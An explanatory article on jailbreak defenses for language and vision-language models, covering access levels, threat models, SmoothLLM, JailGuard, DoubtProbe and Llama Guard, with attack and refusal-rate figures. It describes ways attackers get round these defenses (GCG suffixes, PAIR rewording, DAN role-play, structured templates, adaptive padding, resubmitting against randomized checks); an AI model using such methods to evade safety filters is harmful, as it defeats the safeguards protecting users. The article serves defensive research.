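# Jailbreak defenses: what access to the model they need and which kinds of input they cover

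## What a defense can see, what an attacker can see, and how images and sound reach a language model

A large language model is a program that writes text one word at a time, computing how likely each possible next word is given the words so far and then picking one. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta train these models on very large collections of text, then do a much smaller round of safety training to teach them to decline certain requests, such as requests for help with a crime. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) notes that jailbreaks for ChatGPT have circulated on social media since its first release. A jailbreak defense is an addition or change to a model meant to stop such inputs from working.

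Suppose a developer trains a model never to reveal the murderer in a certain detective novel. When a reader asks directly, the model declines. The reader then uses a jailbreak, rephrasing the question in a roundabout way that the safety training did not include, and the model names the gardener. A defender could screen questions for any mention of the novel, screen answers for any mention of the gardener, or train the model further until it also declines the roundabout question.

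Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) formalize this in their survey *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"). An attacker looks for a prompt P that makes the model's reply R as likely as possible to satisfy JUDGE(R, G) = True, where G is the harmful goal and JUDGE decides whether a reply meets it. A guardrail, their word for a defense that runs outside the model and doesn't change its weights, adds a function Assess, which returns "allow" or "block". If the guardrail inspects the prompt, the jailbreak succeeds only when the same prompt leads to both Assess(P) = allow and JUDGE(R, G) = True. If it inspects the reply, Assess(R) replaces Assess(P).

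### Levels of access

The defenses a defender can use depend on how much of the model they can access. The levels of access are roughly as follows, from least to most.

- Text in and out: the defender can filter or rewrite what goes in, filter what comes out, or send several versions of a request and compare the replies.
- Token probabilities: a token is a word or a piece of one, and a defender who gets the model's probabilities for the next token, which some hosted services return in part, can measure how ordinary or how strange a text is by the model's own reckoning.
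- Activations: these are the numbers a model computes in its internal layers while it processes an input, and a defender who can read them can train a probe, a small classifier that takes activations and estimates whether the input or the reply is harmful.
- Gradients: a gradient gives the direction and rate at which some chosen quantity, say the probability of a refusal, would move if one nudged the input or the weights, and a defender can check whether a new prompt's gradients resemble those of known harmful prompts.
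- The right to change weights: the weights are the numbers that the model learned in training and that determine everything it computes, so a defender who may alter them can retrain the model itself.

Different people can have different levels of access to the same model. A hosted API model runs on its developer's servers, and others can use it only by sending requests. The developer has every level of access, while a shop that builds a customer-service assistant on the model has access only to text and perhaps a few probabilities. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and alter the weights, so the shop has as much technical access as the developer.

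A black-box defense needs only the protected model's inputs and outputs, while a white-box defense needs its activations, gradients or weights. Defenses that need token probabilities fall in between. Researchers call these grey-box, but they define the term differently. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) counts some access to activations as grey-box. *SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 272 studies of prompt security, describes grey-box access as limited signals such as log probabilities. Casper and colleagues also describe "de facto white-box" access, in which an outsider can run any computation on a model through an interface but cannot copy its weights. A developer can therefore give outsiders more than black-box access while keeping the weights secret.

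### The defender's access and the attacker's access

"Black-box" and "white-box" can describe either the defender's access or the attacker's. The two are easy to confuse, but you can infer very little about one from the other. The defender's access is what the people running the defense can read or change in the protected model. The attacker's access is what the attacker can read or change in the model and in the defense.

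SmoothLLM, the defense that Robey, Wong and colleagues proposed in *SMOOTHLLM* (2023), needs only to query the model, but their tests include attackers with a full view inside it. The defense sends the model several randomly altered copies of a prompt and aggregates the replies. One of the attacks they tested uses an open-weight model's gradients to search for harmful inputs. They also ran an adaptive attack, meaning one designed with knowledge of the particular defense. SmoothLLM's random edits leave no gradient to follow, so they built a differentiable stand-in, optimized the attack against it, and tried the result on the real defense.

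*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the opposite arrangement. Its defense for Anthropic's Claude models includes probes that read the model's activations, which an outside user of a hosted model cannot see. Anthropic recruited people to try to break the system by submitting prompts, and the paper reports how many serious vulnerabilities they found per thousand queries.

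A good threat model states what the defender and the attacker can each access. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), which concerns detectors that read activations, does so in detail. Its defender can read the model's activations at every layer and token position but does not retrain the model. Its attacker has the weights, activations and gradients, as well as the defense's settings, including the directions in activation space it monitors and the threshold at which it flags an input. The attacker cannot change the model's weights or the examples used to calibrate the detector. An attacker who knows the model does not always know the defense. For example, if a company puts a private filter in front of an open-weight model, an attacker can compute all the model's gradients and still know nothing about the filter.

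More access gives an attacker more methods. Casper and colleagues tabulate what each level of access allows an auditor to do, and their table also applies to attackers, because an auditor looking for failures does the same work. With queries alone, an attacker can write attacks by hand or automate trial and error. The attacker can also use transfer, which means developing an input on a model whose internals are open and then sending it to one whose internals are not. Keeping a hosted model's internals secret therefore protects it less than one might expect. Token probabilities can guide a search, gradients allow direct optimization, and full access allows fine-tuning, which is further training on examples the attacker chooses.

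Casper and colleagues argue that surviving white-box attacks gives more assurance than surviving black-box ones, since the space of possible inputs is far too large for anyone to cover by querying. This seems right when both attackers have to get an input past a defense, but it does not extend to every kind of access. Hong and colleagues treat malicious fine-tuning and direct edits to the weights as distinct threats, not as stronger versions of prompting through a public interface. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can leave out any external filter. Only a defense inside the weights could stop that person, and they can try to remove it with further training.

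### Checks before, during and after generation

Wang and colleagues also sort guardrails by when they act. Some check the prompt before it reaches the model, some check the model's internal features or gradients during generation, and some check the reply afterwards. Checking the prompt can save the computation needed to produce an answer, but a prompt may conceal its purpose. Checking the reply allows any harmful content to be examined directly, though the user may have to wait longer. Checks during generation typically need white-box access, which Wang and colleagues think limits them to models whose internals the defender can reach.

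When a defense acts is only a rough guide to the access it needs, though. Cunningham and colleagues describe a classifier that reads a reply in batches while the model is still writing it, but doesn't look at the model's internals. Defenses that change the weights are hard to classify by timing, because most of their work happens in training, before any request arrives. Wang and colleagues classify one such method, circuit breaking, as "during", while Hong and colleagues list it as a direct modification of the model.

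### How a picture or a spoken sentence becomes input

A tokenizer cuts plain text into tokens, and the model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token in a table it learned in training. These vectors make up the word-embedding space. The model's layers then transform the vectors in sequence. Each layer produces activations, and the last layer produces the probabilities from which the model picks the next token.

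The reader of the detective novel could also write the question on a card and send a photograph of it. Each kind of input, such as text, image, audio or video, is a modality, and a vision-language model is a language model that also takes images. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses against Multimodal Generative Models* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2024) describes the typical design. An encoder turns the image into a compact set of vectors. Developers often use a ready-made encoder such as CLIP, which learned to match pictures with text. The language model cannot use these vectors directly, so a learned component called a projector maps them into the word-embedding space. The language model then processes them in a single sequence with the vectors of any text that came with the photograph, and writes its reply as text.

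An audio-language model handles a spoken question in much the same way, with an audio encoder in place of the image encoder. Some systems instead replace the projector with a separate model that turns the picture or recording into text, as a speech recognizer does, so the language model doesn't receive anything the text omits, such as tone of voice. Others, including Chameleon and Emu3, convert images into discrete tokens and use one network trained on sequences that mix these tokens with text.

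Liu and colleagues place defenses at four levels of this pipeline: input, encoder, generator (the model as a whole) and output. It helps to split the generator level in two, because reading activations and changing weights require different kinds of access.

| Where the defense attaches | What it can do there | Access it needs | Exists for text alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw input | Screen, clean or add to the text, image or sound | Inputs only | Yes |
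| Encoder output | Inspect or correct the vectors before the language model gets them | The encoder | No separate encoder; token vectors come from a table |
| Activations | Detect harmful requests, or steer the computation | The model's internal layers | Yes |
| Weights | Retrain the model to refuse | The right to change weights | Yes |
| Output | Block or rewrite the reply | Outputs only | Yes |

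The encoder row is the new one. CIDER, one of the methods that Liu and colleagues review, works at the encoder. It removes noise from an image step by step, compares the image's vectors with those of the accompanying text, and rejects the request if their similarity shifts by more than a set amount. A typed question has no image vectors to compare. The encoder is also a new target for attackers, who may be able to obtain it without the language model behind it. They can also split an attack across modalities. In *From LLMs to MLLMs to Agents*, Mao, Cui and colleagues (2025) formulate the multimodal jailbreak as a joint search over text and image, which they expect to make attacks stealthier and harder to defend against.

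The other rows exist for text as well, but a defense made for text won't necessarily work there on a photograph. A filter that searches the raw input for words finds none in an image file. An output filter can still read the reply, which is text however the question came in, but some replies make sense only alongside the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues found this problem with text alone, when attackers got the model to answer in coded language that an output-only classifier could not interpret. If the reader photographs the novel's cast list and the model replies "the fourth name down", a filter needs the photograph to detect the leak. A single probe on the activations could in principle cover every modality, since all of them pass through the same layers after projection, provided that a harmful request leaves similar traces there whether it arrives as pixels, sound or text.

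### Why safety training on text may miss the same request in a picture

Wei and colleagues proposed two explanations for why safety training fails. One is competing objectives. Developers train a model both to follow instructions and to be safe, and an attacker can set these goals against each other. The other explanation, mismatched generalization, matters more for images and sound. Pretraining covers far more kinds of input than safety training does, so a model can understand a harmful request in a form it never learned to refuse, and answer it.

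Wei and colleagues used text examples, written in unusual forms that GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 could decode but that probably did not appear in their safety training. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) uses the same idea to explain why attacks that a model resists individually might succeed in combination, and *From LLMs to MLLMs* (2024) applies it to multimodal models. In a typical vision-language model, the language component learned to refuse from written examples. Developers then attached an encoder and a projector and trained the combined model to describe pictures and answer questions about them. That training may well teach the model to read a handwritten card, but it does not teach the model to refuse a harmful request written on the card unless the training data includes harmful requests in pictures.

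Some evidence links safety failures in vision-language models to the distance between their image and text vectors. *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (2025) measures this gap and reports that models with a larger one are more likely to answer harmful prompts. That correlation could have other causes, but the paper also tests an intervention. It reports that penalizing the gap during pretraining lets the language model's text-based safety training stay effective without additional safety data.

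It is less clear that training can close the gap entirely. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) finds that no linear map aligns existing vision and language representations. It attributes this to images and text carrying different information, so that two things that are close in one representation may be far apart in the other. The paper predicts that this will hold for models of any size, but leaves open whether a nonlinear map could do better. It also hypothesizes that the misalignment causes many known failures of vision-language models, which would explain why these failures persist as the models improve. The two findings are compatible, since a penalty could shrink the gap enough to help with refusals without removing it.

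Wei and colleagues concluded that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect, a principle they called safety-capability parity. They doubted that scale alone would solve the problem, and thought it might make the problem worse if safety training did not broaden along with capabilities. A model that reads images but is protected by a filter that reads only text lacks this parity.

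### Attack success rate and benign refusal rate

Comparing defenses requires at least two numbers. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer under a given attack. Robey and colleagues write it as (1/n) Σ JB(R), where n is the number of attacked requests, R is the reply to each, and JB(R) is 1 if the reply is objectionable and 0 otherwise. The benign refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that are refused, which Wang and colleagues measure as the false positive rate.

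Suppose a tester tries different defenses on the same model, each time sending it 200 harmful requests that use some attack and 1,000 harmless requests. The numbers are invented.

| Defense | Harmful answers out of 200 | Attack success rate | Harmless requests refused out of 1,000 | Benign refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 60% | 10 | 1% |
| Refuse everything | 0 | 0% | 1,000 | 100% |
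| Strict filter | 4 | 2% | 150 | 15% |
| Mild filter | 16 | 8% | 20 | 2% |

A defense should be judged on both attack success rate and benign refusal rate, because refusing everything minimizes the first and having no defense minimizes the second. Robey and colleagues make the point about refusing everything when they note that a trivial defense would never generate any output. The strict filter stops more attacks than the mild one, but it refuses about one in seven harmless users.

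Small differences in the benign refusal rate also matter, because harmful requests are rare in ordinary use. If a service receives a million requests a day and 100 of them are jailbreak attempts of this kind, the mild filter cuts the successful ones from about 60 to 8 but refuses roughly 10,000 more harmless requests a day. Cunningham and colleagues report that an earlier version of their system refused 0.38% of production traffic, and that even this rate made it less practical to deploy.

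Neither rate is a fixed property of a defense. Hong and colleagues treat every attack success rate as the result of a particular combination of model, attack, defense, set of prompts and judge, and they found that changing the judge could change whether one defense appeared to help or hurt. A low attack success rate can also result from a model's limited ability. On the five open models they tested, 20.3% of prompts drew a harmful answer when asked plainly but not after an attack had rewritten them, compared with 4.2% on six models they could reach only through an API. In some of these cases the model had failed to understand the rewritten request. The same caution applies to images and speech, since a model that cannot read handwriting will not follow a handwritten attack, and its attack success rate may rise once it can.

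## SmoothLLM and JailGuard: defenses that only send more queries

A team with only text access to a hosted model can still send the same request several times with small changes and compare the replies. This helps because many jailbreaks work only if the prompt stays almost exactly as the attacker wrote it, while an ordinary question can still be understood despite a few typing errors. Robey and colleagues built SmoothLLM on this difference for text, and *JailGuard* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea to images. Wang and colleagues call such defenses dynamic because they alter the input, whereas a static defense only inspects it.

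### How SmoothLLM works

Robey and colleagues started from GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), the gradient-based attack in their tests. GCG finds a suffix, a string of characters added to the end of a harmful request, that gets the model to comply. The suffix usually looks like gibberish. When Robey and colleagues randomly changed a small share of its characters, the attack success rate fell by at least half at nearly every setting they tried.

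SmoothLLM turns this into a defense as follows.

1. Make N copies of the prompt.
2. In each copy, alter a random q percent of the characters. One version inserts random characters, another ("swap") replaces scattered characters with random ones, and another ("patch") overwrites a continuous stretch.
3. Send every copy to the protected model and collect the N replies.
4. Judge whether each reply is a jailbreak.
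5. Take the majority verdict and return a randomly chosen reply that agrees with it.

The alterations cover the whole prompt, since the defender doesn't know whether it contains a suffix or where one would begin. In the GCG tests, the judge was just a list of phrases such as "I'm sorry", and any reply without one of them counted as a jailbreak. For other attacks, Robey and colleagues used a language model as the judge.

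Suppose the reader of the detective novel adds a GCG suffix to the question about the murderer, and the shop sends the model five copies of the prompt. If four copies get refusals and one gets an answer that names the gardener, the shop returns one of the refusals. Apart from the queries, the shop needs only a judge, which can run elsewhere.

### When a vote helps

Let a be the probability that a single altered copy defeats the attack. If the copies are independent, the probability that the vote defeats it is

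P = Σ C(N, t) · aᵗ · (1 − a)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed from t = N/2 (rounded up) to t = N,

where t is the number of copies that defeat the attack and C(N, t) is the number of ways to pick t copies out of N. When N is even, a tie goes to the defender.

With N = 5, the vote stops the attack if at least three altered copies defeat it. If a = 0.8, the probabilities that exactly three, four or five copies do so are 0.205, 0.410 and 0.328, which add up to about 0.94. If a = 0.4, they are 0.230, 0.077 and 0.010, or about 0.32 in total. Voting therefore does better than a single altered copy in the first case and worse in the second. With eleven copies, the totals are about 0.99 and 0.25. As N grows, the share of copies that defeat the attack settles close to a, so the vote becomes more likely to stop the attack if a is above one half and less likely if it is below. If a is exactly one half, voting over any odd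 number of copies works as often as using one.

The result then depends on a. To calculate it, Robey and colleagues assume that the suffix is "k-unstable", which means that the attack fails if and only if at least k of the suffix's characters have changed. They can then work out how many of the altered positions are likely to fall inside the suffix, and how many of those will get a new character rather than the old one by chance.

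In the SmoothLLM paper, the average attacked prompt for Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, had 168 characters, about 96 of them in the suffix. At q = 5%, SmoothLLM alters eight characters. With swap changes, the formula gives a ≈ 0.99 if k, the number of changed characters needed to break the suffix, is two, 0.51 if it is five, and 0.01 if it is eight. A defender can raise q to break suffixes that withstand more changes, but doesn't know k, and a higher q does more damage to ordinary prompts.

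Some attacks don't fit the assumption. PAIR, for example, uses a second language model to reword a request in fluent prose until the target complies. Such a prompt works through its story or framing, which a model can follow despite some typing errors, so changing a few characters may not break it. The same is true of long role-play templates. The guarantee doesn't cover these attacks, and *a* may well be below one half for them.

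### The original results and later tests

Robey and colleagues compared the two kinds of attack on the same set of harmful requests, using ten copies and q = 5%. The table gives attack success rates in percent. Vicuna is an open-weight chat model.

| Model | GCG, no defense | GCG, SmoothLLM | PAIR, no defense | PAIR, SmoothLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 58 | 1 | 82 | 47 |
| Llama 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
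| GPT-3.5 | 34 | 1 | 76 | 12 |
| GPT-4 | 1 | 0 | 50 | 25 |

On an older set of requests, GCG succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2. SmoothLLM with swap changes and more than six copies of each prompt brought both rates below 1%. The SmoothLLM paper's adaptive attack did no better than ordinary GCG. This is good evidence that SmoothLLM works against suffixes, but an attacker who knows about it can switch to fluent rewording, which still worked on Vicuna nearly half the time.

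The defense also made the models worse at ordinary tasks. With patch changes, q = 5% and 20 copies, Llama 2's score on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. On OpenBookQA, a science test with four options per question, it fell from 33.8% to 25.6%, about what guessing would score. Robey and colleagues describe the OpenBookQA scores with and without the defense as particularly close, which seems to understate the drop. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) reports that character changes give moderate protection against PAIR but have an unfavorable trade-off with ordinary performance. It proposes changes that keep the prompt's meaning.

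Later tests of SmoothLLM by other groups disagree. Zhang and colleagues ran it on 10,000 text prompts with GPT-3.5 as the protected model. The best version classified 74.33% of the prompts correctly but caught only 45% of the attacks. Half of those attacks were prompt injections, which insert an instruction into the input to divert the model from its assigned task, for instance to make a spam filter pass a scam. A list of refusal phrases doesn't detect these attacks, because a diverted model doesn't necessarily produce anything harmful, and a model that isn't diverted just does its task. Results also varied among jailbreaks, with one version catching 90% of the prompts from one attack method and 56% from another.

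Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DoubtProbe*, found almost the reverse on Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. SmoothLLM let through an average of 0.4% of attacks across their benchmarks, but it refused 96.4% of harmless requests. The precision and recall that Zhang and colleagues report imply that it flagged only about 6% of the harmless requests in their tests.

Different ways of identifying refusals may explain part of this gap. Zhang and colleagues looked for refusal phrases, while Yin and colleagues had another language model decide whether the reply withheld useful information. Robey and colleagues noticed that a heavily altered prompt often makes a model reply that the question consists of unrelated words and symbols. Such a reply doesn't help the person who asked, but it contains no refusal phrase. The two studies also used different models and settings, so neither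 figure can be taken as the general rate at which SmoothLLM causes refusals of benign prompts.

### JailGuard: comparing the replies with each other

JailGuard also sends altered copies of the prompt, eight by default, but it checks whether the replies differ from one another rather than whether each one is harmful. If the model gives roughly the same answer to every copy of a harmless question, JailGuard lets the original through. If the model complies with some copies of a jailbreak and refuses others, JailGuard flags the prompt.

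To measure the divergence, it turns each reply into a vector by averaging the vectors of its words, then computes the cosine similarity (a measure of how closely two vectors point in the same direction) between every pair of replies. Reply i then has a row of N similarities, which JailGuard scales to add up to 1 so that it can treat the row as a probability distribution Qᵢ. It compares two rows with the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

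D(Qᵢ ‖ Qⱼ) = Σ Qᵢ(x) · log(Qᵢ(x) / Qⱼ(x)),

which is zero when the rows are identical and grows as they differ. If any pair exceeds a threshold, 0.02 for text and 0.025 for images, JailGuard treats the input as an attack. A separate rule covers the case where every copy fails: if all the replies contain refusal phrases, it flags the prompt even though they agree.

This removes the need for a majority. In the ideal case, where every failed copy gives a clearly different reply, JailGuard catches the attack if at least one copy fails. The probability of this is 1 − (1 − a)ᴺ, which is 0.92 for a = 0.4 and N = 5, compared with 0.32 for the vote. But one odd reply is also enough to flag a harmless prompt. If each copy of a harmless question had a 2% chance of drawing an odd reply, eight copies would produce a false alarm about 15% of the time.

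As Zhang and colleagues raised the number of copies from 2 to 32, the share of text attacks they caught rose from 66% to 100%, but for most alterations overall accuracy peaked between 6 and 14 copies and then fell. One harmless question, about which pole Antarctica is at, was flagged as an attack because a few of the replies gave the same answer in very different words. Requests for ideas, such as names for a group chat, are also wrongly flagged because the model gives different suggestions every time.

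JailGuard has eight text alterations, which its authors call mutators, and ten for images.

| Input | Kind of alteration | Mutators |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Characters | Random replacement, insertion and deletion; added punctuation |
| Text | Words | Synonym replacement |
| Text | Whole prompt | Translation into a random language and back |
| Text | Targeted | Replacement or insertion, concentrated on sentences full of the prompt's most frequent words |
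| Image | Geometry | Horizontal flip, vertical flip, rotation, crop and resize |
| Image | Region | A small black mask in a random place |
| Image | Color and detail | Solarization, grayscale, blur, color changes, posterization |

The targeted mutators exist because role-play jailbreaks tend to repeat the same names and rules, and scattered character changes barely affect a long template. The default setting mixes added punctuation, targeted insertion and translation for text, and rotation, blur and posterization (reducing the number of color levels) for images.

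With this default, JailGuard classified 86.14% of text inputs and 82.90% of image inputs correctly. It caught 86% of the text attacks and 88% of the image attacks, but flagged about 14% of harmless text prompts and about 21% of harmless images, the latter calculated from the reported precision and recall. The text test used GPT-3.5. The image test used MiniGPT-4, an early open vision-language model, with only 400 attacks and 600 harmless inputs. Since 60% of the inputs in each test were harmless, a detector that never flagged anything would have classified 60% correctly.

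These accuracies may also overstate how well the method works, because Zhang and colleagues chose the thresholds and the mix of mutators on 70% of their data, then reported results on all of it. They warn that performance may not hold on unseen attacks and recommend retuning for each protected model.

JailGuard's adaptive test is fairly narrow. The attacker knows how the targeted mutators choose sentences and pads the prompt with harmless text full of repeated words. On 200 prompts, this lowered the detection rate of targeted replacement from 90% to 84%, still slightly above that of random replacement. The test doesn't cover an attacker who searches for a prompt that draws the same harmful reply however the defender alters it. Such prompts already exist. Zhang and colleagues describe one that asks for help with a smuggling scene in a story. The model answered it as if it were harmless, and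 both SmoothLLM and JailGuard missed it.

### From characters to pixels and sound

For other input modalities, the defender can still vote on the replies or measure their divergence, because the replies are still text. But the defender has to replace the alterations and reset the threshold. SmoothLLM's guarantee doesn't carry over either, because it depends on counting changed characters, with replacements drawn from a fixed alphabet. A version for images would need another measure of how much an input has changed, and some reason to think that attacks fail beyond a certain amount of change.

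The right size of alteration is also less obvious for images and sound than for text. Changing one character in twenty leaves most sentences readable and breaks many adversarial suffixes. Changing one pixel or sound sample in twenty produces speckle or crackle, and whether that disturbs an attack depends on how much of the noise the encoder smooths away. Zhang and colleagues therefore rotate or blur the whole image. They did not test sound, where a defender could add noise, shift the pitch or silence short stretches.

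An alteration must also preserve the user's meaning, and whether it does depends on the question. If the reader of the detective novel photographs a handwritten question, a horizontal flip turns it into mirror writing, a crop may cut off the last line, and a mask may cover a name needed to answer it. Converting the photograph to grayscale does no harm unless the question is about a color. Zhang and colleagues note that flips and rotations can significantly change what an image means, yet vertical flips reached 81% accuracy in their tests, among the best of the single mutators. Their harmless images came from training sets for vision-language models, and questions about small print or left and right might have given a worse result.

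In speech, silencing a tenth of a second can remove the word "not", and shifting the pitch can make it harder to answer a question about who is speaking. In text, changing one digit changes the right answer to a sum, and changing one character can break a line of code. Rewriting whole words avoids typos but can change the meaning. In JailGuard's tests, 72% of harmless prompts went unflagged with synonym replacement, 79% with translation, and 86% with the default mix.

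### What the extra queries cost

SmoothLLM sends N queries to the protected model for each request, and Robey and colleagues typically used an N of up to 20. They argue that the attacker still does most of the computing, since GCG needs about 256,000 queries to produce one suffix. But the attacker runs those queries only once per suffix, while SmoothLLM adds queries to every request, harmless or not. With N = 10, it adds nine queries per request, which add up to 256,000 after about 28,000 requests. A service with a million requests a day would receive that many in under an hour.

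The added delay depends mostly on whether the copies run at the same time. On Vicuna, Robey and colleagues measured about 3.5 seconds per prompt with two copies and 4.2 seconds with ten, using random insertions. Yin and colleagues, who allowed only one query at a time, found that SmoothLLM took about 14 times as long as the undefended model. They timed only ten different prompts, so the exact figure is uncertain, but a large slowdown is to be expected when the copies run one after another.

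JailGuard adds similar overhead. Zhang and colleagues estimate that eight copies use 3,600 to 4,000 tokens per prompt, about one cent at GPT-3.5 prices, and take one to two seconds if run as a batch. On MiniGPT-4, a batch of eight needed about 25% more memory than the model alone. They assume that the developer runs JailGuard with an interface that accepts batches. A company with an ordinary API account could still use it, but might have to send the copies separately and would pay for each one.

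### Black-box designs from 2026

Sending the extra queries to smaller models can reduce this overhead. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues, 2026) has small models write several draft replies to the unaltered prompt. A guard model then reads the prompt together with the drafts. Jailbreaks written for a large model often work on a small one too, and the method relies on this. Compared with the same guard reading only the prompt, the method missed 32.4% fewer attacks on average, though the results varied widely. Harmless prompts took 0.59% longer.

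Yin and colleagues' DoubtProbe also alters the prompt, but it uses deliberate simplification instead of random changes. One model call breaks the request into a structured summary. A second rebuilds the request from the summary alone. A third compares the original, the summary and the rebuilt version to check whether anything important is missing. An ordinary request should survive this roughly intact, but a request whose aim is hidden in code, ciphers or scattered fragments tends to lose some of it in the summary, and the rebuilding step cannot restore what was lost. DoubtProbe also separately asks a model whether the original prompt is harmful. It blocks the request if either check fails.

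It works only on text. It needs only the incoming prompt, so the protected model can start generating its reply while the checks run. The system holds back the reply until the checks finish. In the same timing test, this added about 5% to the response time. The checks still require several calls to a large model, which in the main tests was also Qwen2.5-72B.

DoubtProbe lowered the average attack success rate across nine benchmarks from 23.7% to 3.3%, and raised the refusal rate for harmless requests from 0.1% to 1.9%. The attack success rate fell from 45.1% to 4.9% on PAIR and from 15.2% to 0.1% on requests disguised as programming tasks. DoubtProbe was much less effective against DAN prompts, which tell the model to play a character without rules. Their success rate fell from 42.8% to 24.9%. These prompts state their aim in connected prose, so they lose little when a model summarizes and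 rebuilds them. Complicated but harmless requests might lose detail in the process, and the two sets of harmless prompts, general instructions and questions that merely look suspicious, may not test this much.

Each of these defenses misses some attacks, so it makes sense to try combining several. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tested combinations drawn from 15 defenses at three stages: guards that screen the prompt, methods that modify it, and guards that screen the reply. They assumed that attackers can send only single prompts. They picked five strong and varied attacks from a set of 19, discarded defense combinations that made ordinary answers much worse, tested the rest within each stage, and then combined the best across stages. They found that no single defense was best everywhere, but well-chosen combinations gave substantial protection with little loss in the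 quality of ordinary answers.

Their way of counting is particularly relevant to randomized defenses. They give each group of attacks a fixed budget of queries and count a harmful request as successful if any attempt within the budget works. SmoothLLM draws new alterations each time, so an attacker who resubmits the same prompt may get a different result. With five copies and a = 0.8, the vote stops a single submission about 94% of the time. A test that submits each prompt once would therefore measure a success rate of about 6%, while the chance that at least one of 15 submissions gets through is about 59%.

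Luo and Han's results without any defense also suggest that GCG, the attack SmoothLLM handles best, has become less important. With 15 attempts per request, GCG succeeded on 15% of requests to GPT-4o and 2% to Claude Sonnet 4, while asking directly succeeded on 7% and 5%. With 36 attempts, hiding the request inside a structured template succeeded on 98% and 60%, while asking directly succeeded on 8% and 6%. Such templates don't depend on an exact string of characters, so random character changes are much less likely to stop them.

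## Llama Guard and its successors: separate models that check inputs and outputs

A defender can also leave the prompt unaltered and have a second model, called a guard model, judge the conversation. The service uses the guard's verdict to decide whether to pass the prompt on or show the reply. A guard model needs no more access than SmoothLLM or JailGuard. It reads only the protected model's inputs and outputs, so the defender can use the same guard with a hosted model or an open-weight one. Its main limit is the kind of input it can read. A text-only guard can't judge a question sent as a photo, even if the defender has the protected model's weights.

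### A policy, a conversation and a verdict

*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes Meta's first guard model, a small version of Llama 2 that Meta trained further on roughly 10,500 labeled examples.

1. A policy, which is a numbered list of forbidden categories with a description of each. The original policy has six: violence and hate, sexual content, guns and illegal weapons, controlled substances, self-harm, and criminal planning.
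2. A task, which is to judge either the user's messages or the assistant's.
3. The conversation.
4. An output format. The guard must write "safe" or "unsafe" and, if the verdict is "unsafe", list the categories violated.

In an example from the Llama Guard paper, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the assistant suggests stealing one from a zoo. The question should be classified as "safe" and the reply as "unsafe", under the category of criminal planning.

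The guard also provides a score. "Safe" and "unsafe" are single tokens, so the defender can read off

s = P("unsafe" | policy, task, conversation)

and flag the conversation if s is above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold catches more harmful content and flags more harmless content. These are the guard's own token probabilities, so a defender who runs the guard has them even if the protected model returns only text.

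A defender can change the policy without retraining the model because the policy is part of the input. The shop could add a category for revealing the murderer in a detective novel. To prepare the model for such changes, Meta randomly removed categories from the policy during training. When it removed the categories an example violated, it relabeled that example "safe", so the model learned to apply the policy it was given.

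Inan and colleagues tested Llama Guard on a dataset that OpenAI had labeled under its own categories. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes performance over all thresholds and is 1 for a perfect classifier. Llama Guard scored 0.837 with its own policy, 0.847 with OpenAI's categories, and 0.872 when the policy also included descriptions and a few examples. OpenAI's moderation service scored 0.856. On prompts that Meta had labeled, Llama Guard scored 0.945 and OpenAI's service 0.764. Comparisons between guards therefore depend partly on whose policy was used to label the test data.

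### From text to several images

Most later tests report four numbers. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful items that the guard flags. F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R). The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the guard flags. If a service blocks everything the guard flags, the guard adds this rate to the benign refusal rate.

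Llama Guard 2 and the main versions of Llama Guard 3 still accept only text. *OMNIGUARD* (Zhu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) compared the first three generations on five public text datasets and found average F1 scores of 32.7%, 61.1% and 66.0%.

*Llama Guard 3 Vision* (Chi, Karn and colleagues, 2024) describes the first version of Llama Guard that accepts an image. The model takes English text and one image, and covers 13 categories of harmful content. Meta trained it on 22,500 examples for judging prompts and 40,034 for judging replies, and used jailbreaks to get its own models to write some of the harmful replies.

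Llama Guard 4 accepts several images and several languages. Meta's documentation, *Llama Guard 4 12B*, lists the same 13 categories and a 14th, abuse of code interpreters, that applies only to text. The hosting company DeepInfra's page for the model, also titled *Llama Guard 4 12B*, reports about three text-only training examples for each one with images.

The table gives Meta's own results for the two versions that read images. The Llama Guard 4 figures come from NVIDIA, which also hosts the model. NVIDIA's page lists recall and F1, which are enough to calculate the approximate precision.

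| Guard and what it judged | Input | Precision | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 Vision, prompts | Text and one image | 89% | 62% | 5% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision, replies | Text and one image | 96% | 92% | 2% |
| Llama Guard 4, replies | English text | about 55% | 69% | 11% |
| Llama Guard 4, replies | Text in other languages | about 63% | 43% | 3% |
| Llama Guard 4, replies | Text and one image | about 35% | 41% | 9% |
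| Llama Guard 4, replies | Text and several images | about 45% | 61% | 9% |

Meta reports that Llama Guard 4 has higher recall with images than Llama Guard 3 Vision, the model it replaced. On Meta's newer test, recall with one image was about 41% for Llama Guard 4 and 31% for Llama Guard 3 Vision, whose own paper had reported 92% on an earlier test. Both tests are internal to Meta, so outsiders can't check why the results differ so much. Neither test gives a safe estimate of how either model would perform in a particular service.

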